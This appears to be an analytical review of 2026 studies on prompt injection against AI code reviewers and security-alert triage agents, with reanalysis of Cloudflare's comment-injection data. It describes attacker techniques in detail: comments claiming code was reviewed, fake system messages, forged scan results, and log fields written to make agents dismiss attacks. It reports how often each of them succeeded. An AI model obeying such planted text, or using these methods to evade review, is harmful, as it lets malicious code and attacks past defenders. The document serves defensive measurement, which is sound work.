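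With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models caught more of the malicious scripts than with no comments, and Non-frontier model 2 went from 65% to 91%. Cloudflare attributes this to the repetition, which made the comments look like a sign of fraud. That is plausible, but a thousand repeated comments about anything would look odd, and without a placebo we can't know how much the claims of safety contributed.

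The language of the comments made a clear difference to one model. Non-frontier model 3 flagged 68% of scripts with 1,000 English comments, 82% with 1,000 Russian comments, and 79% with Arabic comments. Frontier model 1 flagged 76% with English comments and 83% with each of the other four languages. Those four comparisons are closer to one piece of evidence than four because they all use the same English run. If that run came out low by chance, every other language would look high.

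Most of the remaining differences are small. Cloudflare describes Frontier model 2 as biased against Chinese and Arabic comments, but its table shows that the model's detection rate was 69% for Chinese, 67% for Arabic and 68% for English. Estonian comments lowered detection by three to six points for five models and raised it for the other two. A defender could reasonably track verdicts by comment language, but more flags on Russian comments would not necessarily mean better detection, because the model might also flag harmless scripts by Russian-speaking developers. Cloudflare's corpus contained no such scripts to test this.

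### The fall from 67.3% to 53.3%

Cloudflare's most quoted finding is that the models detected 67.3% of the original scripts, but only 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. Cloudflare calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone" and concludes that subtle comments work best.

The press took this as a before-and-after comparison. *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the 67.3% as the baseline for the same malicious code without the comments. Techzine reports that detection "nearly halves", although a drop from 67.3% to 53.3% is a decrease of about a fifth.

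The two figures describe different sets of files. If each comment is 300 characters long, one comment is 3% of a 10KB script, so that script can never be in the group under 1%. A 3MB script stays in the group until it has about 100 such comments. The group therefore contains few small files but includes large files repeatedly, with different numbers of comments.

Large files are hard to judge even without comments. Of the 100 scripts, 33 were over 3MB, and the models detected those only 17.6% of the time in their original form. The 64 scripts over 100KB had an average detection rate of 51.5% without comments. If the group under 1% consisted mainly of files over 100KB, its 53.3% detection rate would be about what one should expect if the comments had no effect.

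A fairer comparison keeps the set of files fixed. Cloudflare's size table gives detection rates for the original scripts and for versions with one comment and with 20 comments, so each rate can be weighted by the number of scripts in its row. The last row is an approximate calculation and does not come from Cloudflare.

| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
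| Under 100KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100KB–500KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500KB–1MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1MB–3MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| All 100, reweighted | 100 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |

For the original scripts, the five rows contribute 33.9, 18.0, 2.1, 7.0 and 5.8 detections per 100 scripts, for a total of 66.8. That is half a point below Cloudflare's 67.3%, perhaps because the team excluded unusable answers, and the other two totals might be off by a similar amount. One comment lowers detection by less than two points, and 20 comments leave it unchanged. In the table of results by model, the average over the seven models is also similar with no comments (68.0%) and with 20 (67.4%).

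Most of the 14-point fall therefore reflects which files were in the group. Among files over 3MB, there is still a drop of about five points at 20 comments, which may be real.

File size also explains much of the high detection that Cloudflare reports when comments make up a large share of the file. The models detected 97.9% of scripts when comments made up 25% to 50% of the file, and 98.9% when they made up more than 50%. Only small files can easily reach those proportions, and the models already caught 94% or more of the scripts under 500KB without any comments. The rise in detection at 1,000 comments in the results by model is better evidence that heavy repetition increases detection, because those results compare the same 100 scripts.

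### What file size does by itself

Cloudflare suggests that detection was low for large files because large amounts of library code dilute the model's attention, even when the malicious part is in view. Truncation may also have contributed. No model in the test could read more than 2.8MB, so every script over 3MB was cut off for every model, and in some cases the missing part may have contained the malicious lines. The large scripts may also have contained different kinds of abuse from the small ones, but Cloudflare doesn't break the sizes down by kind.

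Other experiments separate these causes better. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved the same vulnerable code to different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, all short enough for the models to read in full. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were more likely to miss the flaw in larger files, and even more so when it was near the end. The models are old and the files were much smaller than Cloudflare's, but the experiment shows that file length and the flaw's position can affect detection even when a model can read the whole file.

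In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 250 malicious code projects in five languages. For JavaScript, the language of the script in which Cloudflare found the notices, the model missed 16.3% of projects when it read all the code (about seven of the 43 that fitted in its context window) and 2.0% when it read only a short extract containing the malicious logic (one of 50). It missed no Python or Go projects either way. The researchers prepared the extracts by hand, knowing where the malicious code was, so an automatic filter would probably do worse.

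A change in file sizes, like a change in the mix of flaws, can therefore look like an attack to someone monitoring an agent. If the share of scripts over 3MB in Cloudflare's corpus rose from 33% to 43% and the rates in each row stayed the same, overall detection would fall from 67% to about 59%, even if no script contained an injected comment. The same reweighting guards against this mistake. The person monitoring the agent can calculate the detection rate in each size band every month, then combine the rates using fixed weights. The raw mix of sizes is worth tracking separately, because attackers may also pad their files to evade detection, and removing injected text won't fix that.

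### Finding the loss that averages hide

Holding the mix of files constant almost eliminates the headline fall, but it does not improve Non-frontier model 1's results. Between no comments and 20, that model lost 23 points while the other six gained a combined 19, so the average over all seven barely changed. An organisation that ran only this model would have lost a quarter of its detections, but it would have seen almost no change if it had pooled the verdicts of all seven.

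Cloudflare publishes results by model and by file size, but not by both combined. If the two tables cover the same calls, they still narrow down which sizes of script Non-frontier model 1 missed. With 20 comments, all the models combined missed only about 1% of the scripts under 100KB and none of those between 100KB and 500KB. So at most about three of Non-frontier model 1's 33 misses were among the 54 scripts under 500KB, and the other 30 or so were among the 46 larger ones. Without comments, it had missed no more than 10 of those 46, so its detection rate on them must have dropped from at least 78% to about 35% or lower.

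This makes the model's original 90% look less impressive. It could read only 376KB at a time, so it flagged most of the large scripts after reading only part of each. It may have flagged large scripts readily whatever they contained. If so, 20 comments could have shifted its threshold for flagging scripts without removing its ability to recognise malicious code. Testing harmless scripts of similar sizes would have helped to distinguish a threshold shift from a loss of that ability.

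A monitor should also look for both rises and falls in approvals. Planted text that asks for approval can make an agent stricter, as it did with Non-frontier model 2, which an alarm set only for rising approvals would miss. The extra flags may not harm detection, but they are still a sign that someone is planting text, and the next agent to read it may respond as Non-frontier model 1 did.

### Answers that are not verdicts

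At 1,000 comments or more, Frontier models 1 and 3 sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare calls this "format breakdown" and warns that software that relies on a clear verdict may never receive the one that triggers a block. It doesn't report how often each model failed this way, and it excluded malformed answers from the table of comment proportions.

Leaving out garbled answers can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model flags 67 of 100 scripts, and added comments turn 12 of its 33 misses into garbled answers. An analyst who drops those 12 calculates a detection rate of 67 out of 88, or 76%, although the model has caught nothing new. Frontier model 1's rate also rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000 comments. Cloudflare describes the rates at that level as shares of the whole corpus, so dropped answers probably don't explain the rise, but readers can't check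 this without the missing counts of garbled answers.

Treating a failure as a clean result causes the opposite error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a case from an experiment on AI reviewers. Out of 540 review sessions with models other than the one that wrote the material, 14 had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, and the scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing. Eight of the 14 came from a single setup with 90 sessions, so the mistake lowered that setup's score in particular.

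A defender who logs failures separately, including over-long inputs, should still report every rate as a share of all items submitted. Zhao and colleagues did part of this by reporting the projects that exceeded the model's context window separately from those it misjudged. When the model was given all the code, 40% of the Python projects exceeded the window, which readers could not have learned from a miss rate of zero alone.

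A rise in failures can then be a sign of planted text, but it has to be compared with the failure rate when there is no attack. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on a log-analysis task with no attack present. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no invalid output at low or medium reasoning effort, but 10 of 27 attempts were invalid at high effort and 15 of 29 at the maximum. An operator who raised the reasoning effort could easily mistake the extra failures for an attack.

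Some attackers aim to make the AI reviewer fail rather than return a favourable verdict. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment written to trigger a model's safety refusal before the model reached the malicious code. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a program linked to North Korea that contained 38 fake system messages intended to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. Neither account establishes that the trick worked on a live system, but both are reasons to separate refusals from other failures and to check whether refusals cluster in files from the same source.

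### Should defenders strip comments?

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before a model sees the code and calls this "trivial but highly effective". It doesn't report testing this, but its results on the original scripts give a rough idea of the effect. Removing 20 inserted comments should return Non-frontier model 1 to about 90%. Removing 1,000 should lower Non-frontier model 2 from 91% to about 65%, because the comments had been helping it.

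That second case is a reason to remove the comments from what the model reads while keeping them as evidence. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The most successful techniques got the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. The text must always be readable, so defenders can search for it, and Fetterman found that at least four actors had copied one such comment word for word into nine other scripts. Searching for known comments will miss newly worded ones, but comments addressed to an AI reviewer are unusual enough that a separate check could flag them for a person.

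Stripping comments also changes verdicts on code that nobody has attacked. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, detected 1,552 vulnerable functions in clean inputs with comments and 1,685 without them, an increase of 8.6%. A team that starts stripping comments therefore needs a new baseline from that date, or the change will look like a shift in the agent's judgement. The next section describes a less favourable result for stripping.

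Attackers can also plant text outside comments, and compiled malware like the North Korean program has no source comments to remove. A review agent may also need comments to judge the author's intent, so one compromise is to run each submission with and without them and compare any change in verdict with the changes caused by placebo edits. This at least doubles the number of calls and doesn't help detect malicious scripts over 3MB, more than four-fifths of which Cloudflare's models missed even with no added comments.

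## Experiments with misleading text in code review

The headline drop that Cloudflare reported came mostly from comparing different sets of files. Five other studies from 2026 avoid this problem by showing models the same code several times and changing only the text around it. Their results still seem hard to reconcile. In one study, misleading comments had no measurable effect on any of eight models. In another, a claim in the prompt that the code was safe cut one model's detection rate from 97% to 4%.

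### Comments that made no measurable difference

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, then made versions that differed only in their comments. The main comparison was between code without comments and code with adversarial comments, such as a claim that someone had already reviewed the code for security. Five commercial and three open models reviewed the programs, for a total of 9,366 evaluations across all versions and prompts.

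The adversarial comments changed the share of flaws that each model missed by between −5 and +4 percentage points. Thornton used McNemar's test, which compares two verdicts on each item, to test whether chance could explain these changes.

Suppose an agent catches 90 of 100 vulnerable programs without comments and 85 with them, with 10 newly missed and 5 newly caught. The other 85 programs got the same verdict both times, so they don't show whether the comments help or hurt detection, and the test ignores them. If the comments have no effect, each of the 15 changed verdicts is equally likely to go either way. Fifteen fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time, so p = 0.30 and the fall could easily be chance. With 16 newly missed and 4 newly caught, p = 0.012, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even then, any added text might have had the same effect,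 so a defender who wants to attribute the fall to the comments' content should compare them with a placebo edit rather than with uncommented code.

None of Thornton's eight models came close to a significant change.

| Model | No comments | Adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly caught | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
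| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.46 |

Altogether, the models missed 48 programs they had caught without the comments and caught 53 they had missed, so there is no sign that the comments pushed verdicts toward approval. The three open models each changed between 22 and 29 of their 100 verdicts. Much of that may be ordinary variation, but Thornton ran each combination only once, so the background flip rate is unknown. The commercial models also reviewed a version with neutral comments, a rough placebo. Their detection rates with adversarial comments were within about three percentage points of their rates with neutral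 ones.

A modest loss could still have gone unnoticed. With 100 samples, a loss of five points or less cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, because even five new misses and no new catches give p = 0.06. The open models' verdicts changed so often that a larger loss could also have gone unnoticed. Among 22 changed verdicts, a ten-point loss means 16 new misses and 6 new catches, which is borderline at p = 0.05.

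The scoring may also have hidden some misses. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the review contained a keyword for it. Adversarial comments often name the flaw they deny, so a review that only repeated such a comment would count as a detection. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel because both versions are scored with the same keywords, but this error can occur only in the version with the comment. The problem is probably small, since an audit found one such false detection among 14 reviews of code with more elaborate comments.

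Those elaborate comments barely improved detection when Thornton compared results on the same 30 programs. They had at first seemed to raise it by 2 to 11 points, but Thornton had added them only to the first 30 programs. Without any comments, the models caught 98.0% of those programs, compared with 90.5% of the other 70.

The study can't reveal class suppression because its 100 programs cover 91 vulnerability types, so at least 82 of the types appear only once. If a comment stopped a model from ever reporting one of those 82 types, the detection rate would fall by only one percentage point. The only hint of a weakness specific to one kind of flaw is a Java program with a complicated authorisation check, which three models newly missed when it had adversarial comments. It would take many more examples to tell whether they missed it because of the kind of flaw or because the program was a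 borderline case.

### Larger effects from text in the prompt

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, got very different results from eight models. Their main dataset, PrimeVul, supplied 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and a harmless counterpart of each. They added a sentence about who wrote the code, why the task mattered or what an earlier check had found. Each kind of sentence had a reassuring and an alarming version, and they compared detection rates between the two.

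The task description in the prompt had the largest effect. Every model caught more vulnerabilities with the alarming version, by 6 to 36 points on the C and C++ functions. Sentences about the author changed Llama 3.3's results by up to 46 points but barely affected the commercial models. Across all three kinds of sentence and two further datasets in Java and Python, 133 of 144 differences were significant under McNemar's test.

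These figures measure the difference between two opposite cues, so they overstate the effect of reassurance alone. Compared with a neutral prompt, a sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code lowered detection by 25 points on average. The opposite sentence, about the damage from missing a vulnerability, left detection almost unchanged. Attributing the code to a senior security engineer lowered detection by roughly 7 to 17 points in four of the open models.

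Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no net response to the code author's seniority. The model caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the prompt named a junior author and 15 only when the prompt named a senior one. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two real effects that cancel out. But ordinary variation between runs would look the same. The 27 changed verdicts out of 435 amount to a flip rate of 6%, well within the range other researchers have measured between identical runs.

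*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, using a neutral prompt and four that suggested or firmly stated that the code was flawed or safe. A firm statement that the file lacked the relevant kind of flaw lowered detection in all six models, including by 7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 (not significant), 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94 for GPT-4o-mini.

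A submitter can't normally edit the reviewer's prompt, so the same researchers then put misleading claims where a submitter could write them. They reintroduced 33 publicly known vulnerabilities into copies of 20 real projects and had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit judge the changes. When the changes had plain descriptions, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

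Fixed templates that claimed authority or correctness, or misdescribed the change, did almost nothing to help the attacker. In 264 tests, only one rejection became an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five reruns. Claude Code also rejected one change when its description contradicted the code, after approving the same change with a plain description. These results cover only fixed wording. An attacker who can test and revise the text on a copy of the reviewer does much better.

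### Persuasive descriptions and what an agent can check

The benchmark by Melo and colleagues also places the misleading text in the pull request, but there it clearly affected the weaker agents. When the description claimed that colleagues had approved the change or that another software package required it, these agents rejected fewer than 35% of the vulnerable changes. When it claimed that the change improved security, they rejected over 50%. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 kept high rejection rates across these claims.

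The most effective claims were ones the agent couldn't check. An agent built on GPT-5.4-nano often rejected changes described as including tests, because it could see that the tests were missing. It couldn't do the same with claims about earlier discussions that it couldn't open. A review agent could therefore ignore any approval that it can't find in the project's records.

The low rejection rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the pull requests. They started with 2,250, ran two inexpensive agents on them and kept the 1,062 that at least one had approved. Both agents were also among the eight in the final test, where their scores were bound to look poor. The researchers also didn't include a plain description for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the changes an agent would have approved without persuasion. The benchmark is better evidence of which descriptions work best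 than of how much any of them lowers detection.

Difficulty varied by class in the same selection. SQL injection accounted for the fewest of the 1,062 pull requests, at 65, because the two inexpensive agents caught it most easily. Out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of a buffer, accounted for the most, at 148.

For memory errors, agents often identified the programming mistake without explaining how an attacker could exploit it. Melo and colleagues counted only reviews that gave a security reason, and on that measure every agent except the one built on GPT-5.5 scored below 50% on out-of-bounds reads. A defender who counts reports per class could have the same problem. If the agent starts describing use-after-free errors as ordinary bugs, the count for that class will fall even though the agent still rejects the code.

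### Why the results disagree

The choice of models explains little of the gap between Thornton's results and those of Shahriar and colleagues, because three models appear in both studies. Adversarial comments changed the detection rates of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 by about one point or less. The same models' rates differed by 21, 20 and 35 points between the two opposite descriptions of what was at stake. The experiments also differ in several other ways.

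| Experiment | Where the text appeared | Compared with | Harmless code included | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Code comments | Bare code | No | −4 to +5 points, none significant |
| Shahriar and colleagues, cues in the prompt | Task prompt | The opposite cue | Yes | Differences of up to 46 points |
| Shahriar and colleagues, combined cues | Simulated pull request | No pull-request details | No | 16% to 97% of earlier detections lost |
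| Alexopoulos and colleagues, claims of safety | Task prompt | Neutral prompt | Yes | −7 to −94 points |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, fixed templates | Pull request | Plain description | No | One change in 264 tests, not repeated |
| Melo and colleagues | Pull request | Other persuasive descriptions | No | Weaker agents rejected under 35% in the worst cases |

The position of the text doesn't explain the gap either. Shahriar and colleagues' reassuring cues also misled models when placed in simulated pull-request details, which a submitter controls, even though a model has more reason to treat the task prompt as the operator's own words. With all the cues combined in those details, the models passed between 16% and 97% of the vulnerable functions they had caught without any such details. The sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code alone made them miss between 25% and 92%. Ordinary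 variation explains some of these misses, because the researchers re-tested only functions that a model had already flagged, but it can't explain the roughly 75% or more that each of the five open models missed with the combined cues.

The position of the text is a plausible explanation, but none of these experiments moved the same sentence from the prompt to the submission while keeping everything else constant. Claude Code and CodeRabbit could also search the project for evidence, which the models in the prompt experiments could not. If position is the explanation, the prompt experiments are a better guide to a persistent injection in an instruction file, and Thornton's results to a comment in a single submission.

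An effect can also be harder to detect on easy code. If text raises an agent's threshold by 0.3 standard deviations, a detection rate of 95% falls to 91%, but a rate of 50% falls to 38%. Thornton's programs were short, with textbook flaws that the commercial models nearly always caught, so a shift that would be obvious on harder code could be too small to distinguish from noise. Easy code can't fully explain the lack of a measured effect, because the three open models had detection rates of only 53% to 72% and still showed no overall loss. With the text added, they missed a total of 34 programs they had caught without it and caught 40 they had missed.

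### Willingness to flag and ability to tell

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that cues make a model more or less willing to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code, which would be a threshold shift. Their evidence is that detection and false-alarm rates moved together across 48 combinations of model and cue. The false-alarm rate changed by 0.994 points on average for each one-point change in the detection rate, and the correlation was 0.965.

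However, the models discriminated poorly to begin with. Between 49% and 55% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, and flagging at random would have given 50%. Suppose a model catches 80% of vulnerable functions and 55% of its flags are correct. Its false-alarm rate is then 65%, so d' is only 0.44, compared with 2.12 for the agent in the earlier example. If a model cannot discriminate at all, its detection and false-alarm rates are equal at every threshold, so changing the threshold changes both by the same amount. The near-perfect match is therefore partly due to the difficulty of the task.

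The harmless functions were hard to recognise because each was the counterpart of a vulnerable one, and such pairs often differ by only a few lines. Most harmless code in a real repository should be easier to recognise. When an agent separates vulnerable from harmless code well, a threshold shift changes the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by different amounts. In the earlier example, the shift lowered the detection rate by 29 points and the false-alarm rate by 17. A defender should therefore check whether d' stays constant rather than expect the two rates to change equally.

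Alexopoulos and colleagues publish both rates, so the same check can be applied to their results. The table compares the neutral prompt with the one that firmly stated the file was free of the relevant flaw. The paper does not report d' and c, which are calculated here from its published rates.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.06 → 0.25 | −1.88 → 1.93 |
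| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.23 → 0.40 | −1.58 → −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.19 → 0.12 | −1.76 → −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.25 | −0.48 → 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.23 → 0.57 | −1.83 → −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.66 | −1.45 → −0.89 |

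The threshold rose in all six models, by between 0.6 and 3.8 standard deviations. Discrimination fell slightly in one model and rose in the others, but with about 250 files in each group, chance alone could easily change d' by 0.2. A threshold shift fits the data well. But as with PrimeVul, discrimination was poor from the start, so these results don't show whether a highly accurate agent would keep its accuracy.

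The false-alarm rates are also somewhat overstated. The researchers examined 240 flags on repaired files and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the repair. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%.

With the claim of safety, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged fewer vulnerable files than with the neutral prompt, but the reasons they gave suggest that most of the flags they dropped had named the wrong problem. The share of Opus's detections that named the actual vulnerability rose from 54.0% with the neutral prompt to 61.5% with the claim. Multiplying these shares by its detection rates shows that Opus found the right flaw in 52% of vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the claim. The same calculation for Sonnet gives 41% and 44%. GPT-4o-mini, however, almost stopped finding flaws, and correctly identified only 8 of 247 with the claim.

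Shahriar and colleagues found the reverse case. When the prompt named a senior author, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed both when the prompt was neutral and when it named a junior author. It identified the right flaw in two of them, was partly right in two more, and described a problem that wasn't there in the other five. All nine would have raised a detection rate based only on verdicts. Anyone who tests an agent on code with known flaws should record which flaw it names as well as whether it flags the code.

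### How a threshold shift looks by class

Text that raises the threshold on every item should lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate and leave d' about the same, but detection will probably fall more for some vulnerability classes than others. Shahriar and colleagues divided 14 common classes into those that require reasoning about what the program does, such as use-after-free and division by zero, and those with a recognisable pattern in the code, such as out-of-bounds writes. Sentences about the author changed detection by an average of 17.0 points in the reasoning group and 8.6 in the pattern group. Sentences about an earlier check changed it by an average of 16.8 and 10.5 points, respectively.

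A single threshold shift can produce much of that difference. With a neutral prompt, four of the models caught an average of 91% of the pattern-based vulnerabilities and 79% of those that required reasoning. If the threshold for both groups rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the rates fall to 80% and 62%, losses of 11 and 17 points. So if use-after-free reports fall faster than reports of out-of-bounds writes, that alone doesn't show that someone has targeted use-after-free. Suppression of one class should produce a sharper contrast, because detection rates for classes of similar difficulty would not change.

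The sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code was an exception to this pattern. It lowered detection of even the obvious flaws, which created a gap of about 25 points in both groups.

### False assurances and false alarms

A threshold shift does not explain how models respond to specific claims about the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) built a program that analyses C and C++ functions and writes notes on risky operations, such as a note on which checks protect an array access. They gave models either true or false notes about the same operations. The false notes described either the missing check in a vulnerable function as present (a false assurance) or an existing check in a repaired function as missing (a false alarm).

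False assurances lowered the detection rate of one model, deepseek-chat, from 75% to 64% on 83 vulnerable functions, with ten functions newly missed and one newly caught (p = 0.012). False alarms raised the share of 67 repaired functions that the model correctly passed from 67% to 79%. All eight changed verdicts went from flagged to passed (p = 0.008), the opposite of what would happen if alarms simply made the model more willing to flag code. Liu and Gao attribute this to the alarm leading the model to look for the check, which it finds in the repaired code. An assurance gives the model less reason to look for the check.

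Liu and Gao tested seven more models, fixing their hypothesis before collecting the data, and the difference held on average. Relative to true notes, false assurances moved verdicts toward what they claimed by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). In four of the seven models, false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points. Results for models that flag nearly everything are harder to interpret, because false alarms can add few flags.

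A note claiming that a specific check exists may leave a different signature from a general cue, because the note is false only for code that lacks the check. If the same note reached every submission, it could lower the detection rate while leaving the false-alarm rate about the same, and d' would fall. Nobody has yet tested this, since Liu and Gao gave false assurances only with vulnerable functions. Still, the possibility means that a stable false-alarm rate can't rule out a persistent injection.

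### Stripping comments and adding scanner findings

Thornton tested four defences, including the comment stripping that Cloudflare recommends. Without comments, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% and Perplexity's from 92% to 91%, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved by three to four points. Thornton concludes that stripping removes context that weaker models need, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek had also caught 89% of the original bare programs, so its rise to 93% with adversarial comments could have been chance.

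Alexopoulos and colleagues had better results from removing text. They stripped the descriptions from the vulnerable changes that had got past the two review tools, then the commit messages and comments where necessary. The tools again rejected all but four, the same four they had approved with a plain description. In Thornton's tests, combining the findings from reading the code with and without comments caught 96.1% of the flaws. The tests included no harmless programs, so Thornton could not count the extra false alarms.

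Thornton's best result came from including a static scanner's warning in the prompt and asking the model to verify it. A static scanner searches source code for known kinds of flaw without running it. With this defence, the average detection rate was 96.9%. The same four models had rates between 92% and 94% without it, but the two sets of figures may not cover the same mix of programs. The defence tests included about 290 evaluations per model and defence, which matches a set in which the 30 easier programs appear several times. On such a mix, the gain would be closer to three points.

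The scanner also never gave the models a false warning or missed a flaw, because Thornton had confirmed that existing tools could detect all 100. Liu and Gao's results suggest that real findings will help less. On their harder functions, showing deepseek-chat every true note changed its accuracy by only two points, which was not significant.

Scanner warnings look fairly safe to give a review agent, since false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy in Liu and Gao's tests. Clean results are riskier. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe, detection fell by 18 points for Qwen3 Coder and 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared with the neutral prompt. A team could give the agent the warnings, withhold any statement that the code is clean, and then compare the agent's verdict with the full scanner report. The warnings should come directly from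 the scanner, because a submitter can put a forged scan result in a pull request.

Telling the model to be sceptical is a less dependable safeguard. In Shahriar and colleagues' simulated pull requests, instructions to ignore the submitter's details greatly reduced misses for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu and Gao's most promising instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but failed on a second set.

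Liu and Gao had more success when they checked each note against the code in a separate call and then showed the auditing model which notes were wrong. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points (p = 0.002) and did not reduce it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

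## Triage of security alerts and issue reports

An attacker often doesn't need to submit anything separately to mislead an agent that triages security alerts, as they would need to submit a change to mislead a code reviewer. The defender's logging copies text from the attack itself into the material the agent reads.

### Evidence written by the attacker

When someone probes a website, the server records the URL they requested, their browser's user-agent string and any username they tried, all of which the visitor chooses. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can therefore carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it, and that the sender needs no account or access to the defender's network. *LogJack* (2026) describes a similar route into cloud logs, since applications usually record user input that causes an error along with the error message.

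The agent needs these fields as evidence, but it also reads fields that come from the defender's systems, such as the time of the request, the server that received it and the detection rule that raised the alert. Injected text can't rewrite the defender's fields, so they are useful for checking the agent's work.

Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster about security operations centres (SOCs), lists decoy investigations and agents that can't reach any conclusion as possible effects, along with wrongly closed alerts. Defenders should therefore also watch for unexplained rises in escalated alerts and failed investigations.

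### Labels, summaries and recommendations

Pandey and Bhujang tested the labels, summaries and recommended responses that GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, produced. The table shows how often each kind of injected text succeeded on the 120 malicious entries with a bare prompt and with the strictest defence. That defence marked the fields as untrusted data and forced the answer into one of a few fixed forms.

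| Injected text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of trusted output | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

For recommendations, success meant that the model advised no action or discouraged escalation.

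The researchers report no results for the same entries without injected text, so the table has no proper baseline. The last row is a rough substitute. Text made to look encoded never got an attack dismissed, so the model probably would have dismissed few attacks without injected text, unless the odd text made it more likely than usual to flag them.

Forcing the model to choose a fixed label may have helped the attacker. False claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time when the prompt only marked the fields as untrusted, but 33% of the time when it also required the answer in a fixed form. With 120 entries in each condition, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the narrower choice led the model to answer "benign" more often. An operator who switches to fixed labels because they are easier to count should therefore measure the detection rate again.

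The researchers also wrote a program that simulated a model's behaviour using earlier published results. It predicted that blunt commands would hide 92% of malicious entries from a labelling agent with a bare prompt, but they hid none from GPT-4o-mini. Success rates measured on older models can be badly wrong for newer ones, and this includes the GPT-4o-mini results, since that model is now old too.

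### Summaries that leave out the attack

The 96% success rate in the table illustrates the blind spot described in the first section, because the summaries hid or softened the attack but the researchers counted no explicit benign labels. Marking the fields as untrusted reduced the success rate to 75%, and adding a filter for suspicious keywords reduced it to 27%. With fixed templates, the rate was 38%, and there were still no explicit benign labels.

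A defender can look for these omissions by comparing each summary with facts from their own systems. If the alert came from a rule for SQL injection, a program can check whether the summary mentions SQL injection and names the affected server. Some omissions will be correct, because detection rules are often wrong, so the useful measure is the change in each rule's omission rate.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support a benign judgement. Those citations could also show how often a benign judgement rests only on fields that an outsider can write. An increase would be worth investigating even if the number of closed alerts stayed the same.

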